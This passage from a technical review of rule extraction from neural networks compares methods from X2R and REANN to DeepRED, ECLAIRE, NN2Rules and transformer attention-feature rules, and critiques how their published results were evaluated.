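The only published comparison of X2R with similar rule generators seems to be in several overlapping papers by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, posted online in 2010. Their program REx generates rules in much the same way as X2R. Their complete procedure, REANN, trains and prunes a network, discretises its hidden units, and then uses REx to generate rules from the results. The papers report the same results under both names.

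Two of the datasets are tiny. One has 11 cases, and the task is to predict the season from the weather, the trees and the temperature. The other is the golf data, which covers 14 days. Liu and Tan had used both to demonstrate X2R on different types of data. University of Regina's *Factors Affecting Golf* also uses the golf data, to show beginners how to run C4.5.

Kamruzzaman lists the following numbers of rules, and an accuracy of 100% for every program.

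| Program | Rules for seasons (11 cases) | Rules for golf (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| REx | 5 | 3 |
| X2R | 6 | 3 |
| RULES | 7 | 8 |
| RULES-2 | Not listed | 14 |

Pham and Aksoy developed the programs RULES and RULES-2. In *RULES* (1995), they describe the first as a simple learning algorithm that extracts if-then rules from training examples. Neither RULES nor X2R needs a network.

On golf, REx and X2R have the same number of rules, average number of conditions and accuracy. Kamruzzaman's discussion of the golf results gives the rule counts for RULES and RULES-2 but omits X2R, the only program that REx did not beat. On seasons, REx has one fewer rule than X2R. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kamruzzaman gives REx four season rules instead of five because that count omits the default rule. If Kamruzzaman took X2R's count from a paper that treats the default rule differently, the gap could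 be two rules or none.

The golf rules are easy to check by hand. REx's list is:

1. If it is sunny and humidity is at least 85, then don't play.
2. If it is rainy and the wind is strong, then don't play.
3. Otherwise, play.

| Weather | Days | Did people play? | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, humidity 85 to 95 | 3 | No | 1 |
| Sunny, humidity 70 | 2 | Yes | 3 |
| Rainy, strong wind | 2 | No | 2 |
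| Rainy, light wind | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Overcast | 4 | Yes | 3 |

The rules classify all 14 days correctly. But no sunny day had a humidity between 70 and 85, so a threshold of 75 or 80 would also have scored 100%. These rule sets classify a sunny day with a humidity of 82 differently, and we cannot tell from the data which is right. A program could also score 100% by memorising every day as a separate rule, and RULES-2 did not summarise the data at all, since it produced 14 rules for 14 days.

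A test on new days would at least have penalised memorisation. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* states that the first half of each dataset was used for training and the second half for testing, but it reports the same training and test results for seasons (11 out of 11) and golf (14 out of 14). A real split would have put seven days in each half of the golf data. The identical totals show that these rules were scored twice on the same cases.

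A real split would probably have given a much worse result. In the usual order of the golf data, the first seven days include two sunny ones, and nobody played on either. The shortest rule for these is "if sunny, then don't play", so a program that looks for the shortest rule would not need to add a condition about humidity. The second half has three sunny days, and people played on two of them. The rules would therefore get at least two of the seven test days wrong and score no more than 71%.

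### Iris, breast cancer and diabetes

The other datasets are larger, but comparisons on them have different problems. The iris task is to identify the species of 150 flowers from the size of their petals and sepals. Kamruzzaman reports an accuracy of 97.33% for REx in one table and 98.67% in another, which compares REx with other programs.

Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010), in *Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, make clear that the higher figure is the accuracy on the 75 training flowers and the lower one is the accuracy on the 75 test flowers. They nevertheless also use the training figure in their own comparison, which puts REANN first with 98.67%, one flower ahead of two methods with 97.33%. On the test flowers, all three would have tied.

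The rules classify a flower as setosa if its petals are at most 1.9 cm long. Otherwise, they classify it as versicolor if its petals are at most 4.9 cm long and at most 1.6 cm wide, and as virginica if not. They make only three mistakes on the full dataset, which is consistent with one in the training half and two in the test half.

Kamruzzaman and Islam are less clear about how they divided the flowers. They say they trained on the first 75, but the standard file is sorted by species, so its first 75 flowers include no virginica. They must have changed the order, and nobody can repeat the test without knowing the new order.

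For breast cancer and diabetes, they compared REANN's accuracy on new patients with published figures for other methods.

| Program | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| REANN | 96.28% | 76.56% |
| NN-C4.5 | 96.1% | 76.4% |
| NN Rules | 96% | 76.32% |
| C4.5 | 95.3% | 70.9% |
| OC1 | 94.99% | 72.4% |
| CART | 94.71% | 72.4% |

(OC1 and CART are decision-tree programs. "NN Rules" means rules that Setiono and Liu extracted from networks.)

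Kamruzzaman and Islam conclude that REANN performed best on both the breast-cancer and diabetes tests. Each patient accounts for 0.29 percentage points in the breast-cancer test, which had 349 patients, and 0.26 in the diabetes test, which had 384. In both tests, REANN's lead over the next program is less than one patient's share of the score. Small changes in which patients went into the test set would move these scores by a point or more.

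The other programs' results also come from different publications, which may have divided the patients differently. For breast cancer, the figures for NN Rules come from Setiono and Liu's *Symbolic representation of neural networks* (1996). For CART, Kamruzzaman and Islam cite a 1984 book that describes the program, but the CART figure must have come from somewhere else, because doctors in Wisconsin did not start collecting the breast-cancer data until 1989.

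The size of the rule sets is again hard to judge. For breast cancer, the same comparison lists four rules with an average of three conditions for Setiono and Liu's network, and seven rules with an average of 1.75 for a decision tree. The network has fewer rules, but there is as much to read because each set has about 12 conditions in total.

REANN's breast-cancer list is shorter, with one rule of three conditions and a default. It classifies a tumour as benign if clump thickness is at most 0.6, bare nuclei at most 0.5 and mitosis at most 0.3, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise as malignant. The diabetes rule likewise requires a scaled "age" of at most 0.69, which Kamruzzaman and Islam do not convert to years. A doctor would need the conversion before using the rule.

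Kamruzzaman and Islam report no fidelity for any dataset. For breast cancer, the rules and the pruned network each misclassify 13 of the 349 test patients. Fidelity could therefore range from 92.6%, if they misclassify entirely different patients, to 100%, if they misclassify the same ones. Close agreement is likely because the network has only one hidden unit and five links, but such a small network would also be one of the easiest to describe. Their conclusion that neural networks "should no longer be regarded as black boxes" goes far beyond what results from such a network can support.

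### Taha and Ghosh's three techniques

Two other researchers, Ismail Taha and Joydeep Ghosh, proposed three extraction techniques in 1996, and these also appear in Kamruzzaman and Islam's iris comparison. As *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* describes them, BIO-RE treats the network as a black box, while the other two use its weights and are closer to the subset method:

- BIO-RE (Binarized Input-Output Rule Extraction) extracts rules with true-or-false conditions from a network of any kind.
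- Partial-RE looks only for the most important rules. It sorts each unit's incoming links by weight and starts by searching for single links that can activate the unit whatever the other links carry.
- Full-RE looks for all the rules that a unit's weights imply. It accepts inputs with any range of values, and works for any unit whose activation always rises with its net input.

Partial-RE and Full-RE attach a certainty to each rule, which in Partial-RE is the activation that the unit reaches. Suppose that a unit has a bias of 5 and links with weights of 7, 4 and 2. The first input alone activates the unit, because 7 exceeds 5. With the other inputs off, the activation is 0.88, which becomes the certainty of the rule "if the first input is true, then the unit is active". SUBSET would produce the same rule without a certainty. The certainty shows that the unit is not fully on, and this information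 is lost when units are assumed to be either on or off.

The three techniques gave very different results on the iris data.

| Technique | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO-RE | 4 | 3 | 78.67% |
| Partial-RE | 6 | 3 | 78.67% |
| Full-RE | 3 | 2 | 97.33% |

The reason is probably the form of the inputs rather than the search for rules. Full-RE can use the measurements themselves. A program that splits each measurement at a single point can only classify petals as "long" or "short", which may not be enough to tell three species apart. BIO-RE ignores the weights and Partial-RE uses them, but they have exactly the same accuracy, which also suggests that the form of the inputs is what limits it.

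Fidelity would help to settle this. If the rules from BIO-RE agreed with their network in nearly every case, the network must have been inaccurate too, and the extraction reproduced it faithfully. If they often disagreed, the errors came from the extraction. The comparison of NeuroRule with C4.5 has the same uncertainty, and the choice of input boundaries also influenced its result.

### Better tests and a missing one

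Later work has used stricter tests, though mostly on other methods. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* used ten repetitions of stratified tenfold cross-validation, in which each part of the data has about the same mix of classes, on 25 two-class problems. According to the paper, studies of rule extraction from single networks very rarely used even one round of tenfold cross-validation. NeuroLinear and the M-of-N method are exceptions. NeuroRule and REx were tested on a single division of the data.

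Duch (2010), in *Logical rules extracted from data*, collected rules for many of the standard datasets, including iris, breast cancer, heart disease and the MONK's problems. The collection includes confusion matrices, which count how many cases of each class the rules assigned to each class. For breast cancer, a confusion matrix separates missed tumours from false alarms, a difference that matters greatly to doctors. REANN's 13 mistakes could be all missed tumours or all false alarms.

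No published study appears to have applied the subset method, the M-of-N method and X2R to the same trained networks. Towell and Shavlik compared the first two, and the Singapore researchers compared their X2R-based system with C4.5. Both sets of experiments included C4.5, but on different datasets, so the C4.5 results cannot be used to compare X2R with the other two methods. Lu and colleagues nevertheless wrote that no other work on neural networks could generate rules as good as NeuroRule's. They cited Towell and Shavlik's paper but did not test the M-of-N method.

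The two groups' experiments may have been most similar on DNA. Setiono split hidden units for a genetic problem with 60 attributes, which was probably the same splice-junction problem that Towell and Shavlik used. But Towell and Shavlik built their networks from textbook rules, while Setiono started with an ordinary network and pruned it. A difference in accuracy between the rules could therefore come from the textbook knowledge, the pruning or the extraction.

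These methods would be difficult to compare directly because most of them change the network before extracting rules. The M-of-N method averages the weights and retrains the biases, and NeuroRule removes most of the links. If researchers measured fidelity against each altered network, a method could score well by first making the network easier to describe. They would instead have to keep the original network, give each method its own copy, and compare all the rules with the original on cases that none of the methods had used.

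The choice of network would also affect the result. A network built from rules has weights that fall into groups, which suits M-of-N. A heavily pruned network has so few links per unit that a complete subset search becomes possible, but its weights may not form groups. X2R depends less on the weights, but it needs hidden activations that fall into a few clear intervals. A fair test would therefore need several kinds of network, and the methods would probably rank differently on each.

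## Extracting rules from deep networks and transformers

Most of the methods described so far were designed for networks with one hidden layer and at most a few dozen hidden units. Modern networks have many layers, which makes rules harder to extract and to read.

Unlike the units of a KBANN network, the units of a deep network trained from random weights have no names. Naming them after training is difficult because one unit often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept may correspond to a pattern across many units. Many deep networks also use ReLU units, whose output can be zero or any positive number. A method that treats each unit as on or off would count outputs of 0.1 and 30 both as "on", although they affect the next layer very differently.

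An extractor that works layer by layer must also combine its rules, and this multiplies them. Suppose that every condition on a unit can come about in three ways, each of which requires two conditions in the layer below. A single rule with two antecedents about the third hidden layer then grows like this:

| Layer that the rules refer to | Number of rules | Antecedents in each |
|---|---|---|
| Third hidden layer | 1 | 2 |
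| Second hidden layer | 3² = 9 | 4 |
| First hidden layer | 9 × 3⁴ = 729 | 8 |
| Inputs | 729 × 3⁸ = 4,782,969 | 16 |

Many of these rules would contradict themselves or repeat one another, as some did for Function 2. But a program usually has to write out the combinations for a layer before it can discard any, and it may run out of memory first.

### DeepRED and ECLAIRE

In 2016, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen presented *DeepRED*, an algorithm for extracting rules from networks with any number of hidden layers. They knew of no earlier method tested on such networks. Like earlier methods, DeepRED describes each layer in terms of the one below and then combines the descriptions by substitution, but it uses decision trees instead of searching through weights.

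DeepRED extends CRED, a 2001 method for networks with one hidden layer. It feeds the training cases through the network, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and trains a C4.5 tree to predict the network's answer from them. The tree might yield the rule "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, then class 1". DeepRED then trains another tree for each of these two conditions, using the activations one layer further down, and continues until it reaches the inputs.

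The trees set the thresholds, so DeepRED needs no separate step to discretise activations. But it fits its rules to the activations that occur in the training cases, without examining the network's weights. Its rules, like X2R's, can therefore be wrong for combinations that those cases do not contain.

DeepRED's best result came from a network that determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are true. An ordinary decision tree trained on this network's outputs did no better than chance on new cases, because no input is informative by itself. Given 150 of the 256 possible cases, DeepRED reproduced the network perfectly. It needs fewer cases because each of its trees only has to learn one small step of the calculation. However, Zilke and colleagues had constructed this network by hand, so its hidden units probably had unusually clear meanings. The extracted rules are always correct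 because the network is, but there are 128 of them, with eight antecedents each.

The other four networks learned from data. For these, Zilke and colleagues report fidelity and the total number of antecedents, but not the accuracy of the rules. DeepRED did better than the ordinary tree on one artificial problem and worse on another that suits decision trees. About 46% of its 141 runs failed, mostly because they needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory. For a network that separates the handwritten digit 1 from other digits, only four of 21 runs succeeded, all after pruning some of the 784 inputs. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, from the same university group, instead retrained deep networks to make rule extraction easier.

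Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, removed the step that multiplies the rules. Their algorithm, ECLAIRE, also uses decision trees, but in a different way:

1. For each hidden layer, find rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
2. For each of these rules, mark every training case according to whether it meets all the rule's conditions.
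3. Find rules that predict this mark directly from the inputs, and give them the original rule's conclusion.
4. Pool the rules from all the layers and classify new cases by majority vote.

DeepRED replaces each condition separately and then has to combine the alternatives, whereas ECLAIRE replaces the whole set of conditions at once. If ECLAIRE finds three ways for the inputs to satisfy the rule in the first table, it replaces that rule with three, however many layers lie in between. ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training cases and m the largest number of units in a layer.

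ECLAIRE's final rules don't show how one layer builds on another. Its predictions also come from a vote among the rules, so a reader cannot take any one rule as the network's answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with black-box rules, which come from a decision tree trained on the network's inputs and outputs. The table covers five of their six tasks, and each cell gives the accuracy, fidelity and average number of rules.

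| Task | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE | Black-box rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problem | 87.3%, 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.8%, 91.4%, 87 | 52.6%, 53.0%, 1 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 92.0%, 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.1%, 94.7%, 48 | 92.7%, 93.0%, 22 |
| Particle physics (MAGIC) | 78.7%, 81.0%, 5,143 | 84.6%, 87.4%, 396 | 82.8%, 85.4%, 58 |
| Particle physics (MiniBooNE) | 84.2%, 86.4%, 263 | 91.4%, 94.6%, 1,485 | 91.5%, 94.1%, 151 |
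| 26 letters | 4.1%, 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.8%, 60.3%, 468 |

ECLAIRE clearly beats DeepRED. It produced a larger rule set than DeepRED only on MiniBooNE, where the researchers had to restrict DeepRED's trees severely to finish within six hours. It compares less favourably with black-box rules. In the artificial problem, the class depends on whether the first two of ten numbers fall on the same side of 0.5. Neither number predicts the class alone, so the black-box method found only a default. ECLAIRE did well, although it produced 87 rules when two and a default would have been enough. On the real two-class tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity was at most two points higher than that of the black-box rules, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On letters, the black-box rules were better, and both sets were far less accurate than the network, which reached 95%.

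The paper gives the accuracy of the MiniBooNE network as 97.9%, which cannot be right. By the limit derived earlier, rules that are 91.4% accurate could agree with such a network in at most 93.5% of cases, but the paper reports 94.6%. The 97.9% figure is identical to the one for a breast cancer network, so it may be a copying mistake.

### Exact rules for ReLU networks

*NN2Rules*, by Roshan Lal and Varun Mithal, extracts rules from the weights without needing training cases. Like the subset method, it searches for sets of inputs whose combined weights exceed a threshold, but it does not assume that units are either on or off.

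A ReLU unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum. NN2Rules therefore describes each unit as a list of rules, each paired with the unit's output when that rule applies. In Lal and Mithal's example, a network predicts from colour and size whether a tomato is ripe. One hidden unit outputs 1 for a medium or big red tomato and 0 for a yellow or small one. For the next layer, the program combines the rules of the units below, adds up their weighted outputs, and searches for rules again. It ends with an exact list of the cases in which the network answers "ripe", namely medium or big red tomatoes. All inputs must be categories, so numbers must first be divided into intervals.

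This full list always agrees with the network. Lal and Mithal also made a short list by dropping every rule that covers no training case.

| Dataset | Accuracy, network and full list | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Accuracy, short list | Fidelity, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 85.4% | 12,802 | 553 | 85.1% | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 2,064 | 134 | 65.4% | 95.9% |
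| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cars | 96.2% | 182 | 163 | 94.2% | 94.5% |

These networks had only nine hidden units, in layers of six and three, but the full rule list for income is about seven times as long as a list of all 1,793 distinct positive training cases. Some of this length is avoidable, because the program always considers the features in a fixed order, which splits single rules into several.

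Shortening the list can remove the information a reader most needs about the network's mistakes. On nursery admission, the short list agreed with the network in 98.5% of test cases, but in only 53% of the cases the network got wrong. An ordinary decision tree agreed with the network in 88% of those cases. On income, the short list matched 98% of the network's mistakes.

### One layer at a time

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez avoided substitution by describing each unit with an M-of-N rule about the layer directly below it. They took that layer's activations from the network, so errors in one layer's rules did not affect the next layer's. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every part of an image.

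The antecedents are conditions such as "this unit's activation is at least 0.2". To choose the thresholds, the program first finds the activation of the target unit that best separates the network's final answers, measured by information gain. It then finds the threshold for each input unit that best predicts whether the target is above its own threshold. If the link between an input unit and the target has a negative weight, the program negates the condition. A filter has a copy of its unit for every position in the image, and the program describes only the copy that is most informative about the network's answer.

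Next, it sorts the inputs by the size of their weights. For each N it considers only the N inputs with the largest weights, combined with every possible M. For 25 inputs, this leaves 325 rules, apart from trivial ones such as "always active". The best rule is the one with the lowest loss:

loss = error + β × complexity

complexity = log(M × number of ways to choose M from N) / log(largest possible value)

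The error is the share of cases in which the rule and the unit disagree. The complexity depends on how many antecedents the rule would have if rewritten as conjunctive rules, so "5 of 13" does not count as a single simple rule. A larger β favours simpler rules.

One unit in the first layer of a network for classifying pictures of clothing looks at a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted three rules for it, and their formula gives these losses:

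| Rule | Antecedents when expanded | Complexity | Error | Loss, β = 0.01 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% | **0.030** | 0.074 | 0.51 |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% | 0.044 | **0.057** | 0.18 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.13 | **0.13** |

Each value of β selects a different rule. (The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are probably fractions. It also prints an error of 0.013% for the final layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, where its own table lists an accuracy of 98.7%.)

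Late layers were usually easier to describe than early ones, though not always.

| Network | Layer | Complexity | Agreement with the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ratings | First hidden layer | 0.131 | 90.3% |
| Car ratings | Second hidden layer | 0.069 | 98.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Final layer | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothing | Final layer | 0.06 | 98.8% |
| Faces | Final layer | 0.024 | 99.9% |

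In the digit networks, rules for what seems to be the second layer were wrong in about 6% to 10% of cases, depending on how complex the rules were. The third layer, just before the final one, was the hardest to describe in two of the three networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of its inputs individually matter too little to appear in a rule but have a large effect together. This is the same problem as the ten small weights in the first section, on a larger scale.

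The accuracy figures for final layers make the extracted rules look better than they are, because each output unit should be inactive for most images. A unit for one digit should be active for only about a tenth of the images, so a rule that always gave "inactive" would score about 90%. The face data contain 40 people, so the same rule would score 97.5% on them. The extracted rules still remove most of the errors that this rule would make.

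The abstract also overstates how general the result is by describing the final layers of both convolutional networks and autoencoders as highly explainable. The experiments produced no accurate rules of any complexity for the final layer on top of the autoencoder, a network that learns its hidden layers by reconstructing its inputs. How the network was trained apparently matters as much as the position of the layer.

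In another test, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with their most complex rules and tested them on 1,000 digits altered to fool the network. The original network misclassified all of these images, but the rules classified 376 correctly, which may make them useful as a defence. However, although the rules matched the final layer almost perfectly on ordinary digits, they disagreed with the network on more than a third of the altered ones.

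### Rules on top of a vision transformer

Most recent image and language models are transformers. A transformer divides its input into pieces, such as patches of an image or parts of words, and uses attention to combine information from different pieces. How much each piece contributes to another depends on the whole input. Units in a vision transformer are harder to name than filters in a convolutional network, because a filter often responds to one local pattern, while a vision transformer mixes information from the entire image.

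Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replaced the final layer of a vision transformer with 128 new units and trained the model so that rules could be extracted from their activations. The training penalty has three parts. One pushes each activation towards 0 or 1, another keeps most units inactive, and the third makes activations similar for images of the same class. After training, the method rounds the activations and records them in a table with one row per image. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then generates rules from the table, much as X2R did for NeuroRule.

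For pictures of bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, three rules were 99% accurate:

1. If there is a bed, then bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if there is no refrigerator or other kitchen feature, then bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if there is a refrigerator, then kitchen.

The rules must be read in order, because the second makes no sense without the first. Across seven image datasets, the rule sets averaged about 12 antecedents and were about five percentage points more accurate than a standard vision transformer, while a similar method for convolutional networks had lost about ten points. On images of ten kinds of room, the rules scored 94% and the standard model 76%. However, the standard model did not get the special training, so the improvement may come from that training rather than from the rules.

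The names in the rules are less reliable than the accuracy. A program names each unit by comparing labelled objects with the image regions that the unit responds to. Of the three units in the example, one responds consistently to beds, but the other two respond to mixtures of things, so "refrigerator" may be a misleading name for what the model detects. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a more direct check, which blurs part of an image and tests whether the unit switches off. If it does, that region probably helped to activate the unit.

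*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calls Padalkar and Gupta's method an important step towards extracting rules from transformers. But the method fits its rules to the activations that the twelve transformer blocks produce. The rules cover only the last step of the decision and don't explain how the blocks compute those activations.

### Rules for attention in a language model

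Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked further inside a language model, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI published in 2019. Because a single unit can respond to many things, they used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a layer's activations into a few active "features" from a long list. A feature often has a clearer meaning than a unit, and the translation leaves the language model unchanged.

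They looked for three kinds of rules about when an attention feature is active:

- A *skip-gram* rule requires one feature to appear somewhere before another. For example, one attention feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An *absence* rule describes something that suppresses the feature.
- A *counting* rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature is more active when the word "games" appears several times.

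Skip-gram, absence and counting rules correspond roughly to older rule forms. A set of skip-gram rules is a list of alternative conjunctive rules, an absence rule acts as a negated condition ("not E"), and a counting rule sets a threshold on a number, as an M-of-N rule does.

To find skip-gram rules, the program calculates two scores from the model's weights. The value score measures how strongly the earlier feature promotes the attention feature, and the attention score measures how strongly the later feature draws attention to the earlier one. With 24,576 features on each side, there are about 604 million pairs. The program keeps the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 later features with the highest attention scores. It then ranks these 10,000 pairs either by their scores alone or by their influence when the model is run on a small set of examples.

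One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". If "twitter" also appears, the feature is suppressed.

| Earlier text | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

Attention weights always add up to 1, so "twitter" takes attention away from "://" while contributing almost nothing itself. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect by adding copies of such distracting words to the start of texts, and on average the feature's activation fell further with each copy. They give inconsistent figures for how common absence rules are, ranging from over a quarter of features to a majority.

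They tested rules for 100 features in each attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer). The rules had to predict whether a feature was active in texts where its activation was either very high or zero. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, but higher layers needed more rules and generally had lower scores.

The researchers acknowledge that the test was fairly easy. The inactive texts were a random sample, so few of them closely resembled the active ones, and rules that apply too widely could still score well. The rules also depend on other features. In the first layer these correspond to particular words or parts of words, but in later layers somebody has to describe them too.

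### How much of a model rules can describe

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the autoencoder for each has 2,048 features. Describing every feature with 100 rules would take about 29 million rules. Those rules would not cover the other layers, which process the results of attention. Current language models are also much larger than GPT-2 small.

Research from 2026 does not suggest that a complete account is close. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) finds readable circuits, or groups of connected units that produce a particular behaviour, in a small transformer built for this purpose. These circuits involve simple story conventions and the states of characters. The paper notes that a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or world knowledge, so this result does not show that those abilities have readable descriptions. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*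 (2026) describes an example where four features capture the role of the word "growing" in a sentence, but warns that more features are usually active and that some are hard to interpret.

Other new methods continue the older approaches. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) is a decompositional system for deep networks. *Bern2Edge* (2026) derives candidate rules from the shapes of activation functions that the network learns and, like MofN3, it needs a special type of network.

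Extracting rules from only part of a model can be worthwhile. A final layer may depend on only a few of its inputs even when the layers below are very complicated, and a short rule then shows which units to investigate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest combining such rules with methods that show which parts of an image matter to those units. Rules for a single feature can also reveal unexpected effects, such as that of "twitter", without explaining the rest of the model. Researchers probably have to test each model to find out which parts are suitable for rule extraction. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) found systematic differences between convolutional networks, language transformers and vision transformers in whether they can be divided into meaningful parts.

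Describing a whole deep network with rules raises problems that faster programs will not solve. The exact list for nine hidden units already had 12,802 rules. Approximate rules are shorter, but their errors build up across layers. If the rules for each of twelve layers were right in 98% of cases and their errors were independent, all twelve would be right at once in only 78% of cases. Wurm proved that even checking a proposed rule against a whole network is computationally hard in general.

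It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from the networks and how much from the methods. Odense and d'Avila Garcez concede that a more thorough search might find simpler rules. They also found that hidden units with an S-shaped activation function had simpler rules than ReLU units, so different training might help, but that is little use to someone who needs to understand an existing model. Better features may be more useful in that case, and Friedman and colleagues suggest training autoencoders to favour features with short rules. Such an autoencoder might leave out whatever does not fit a short rule, so researchers would also have to measure how much of the model's behaviour its features preserve.
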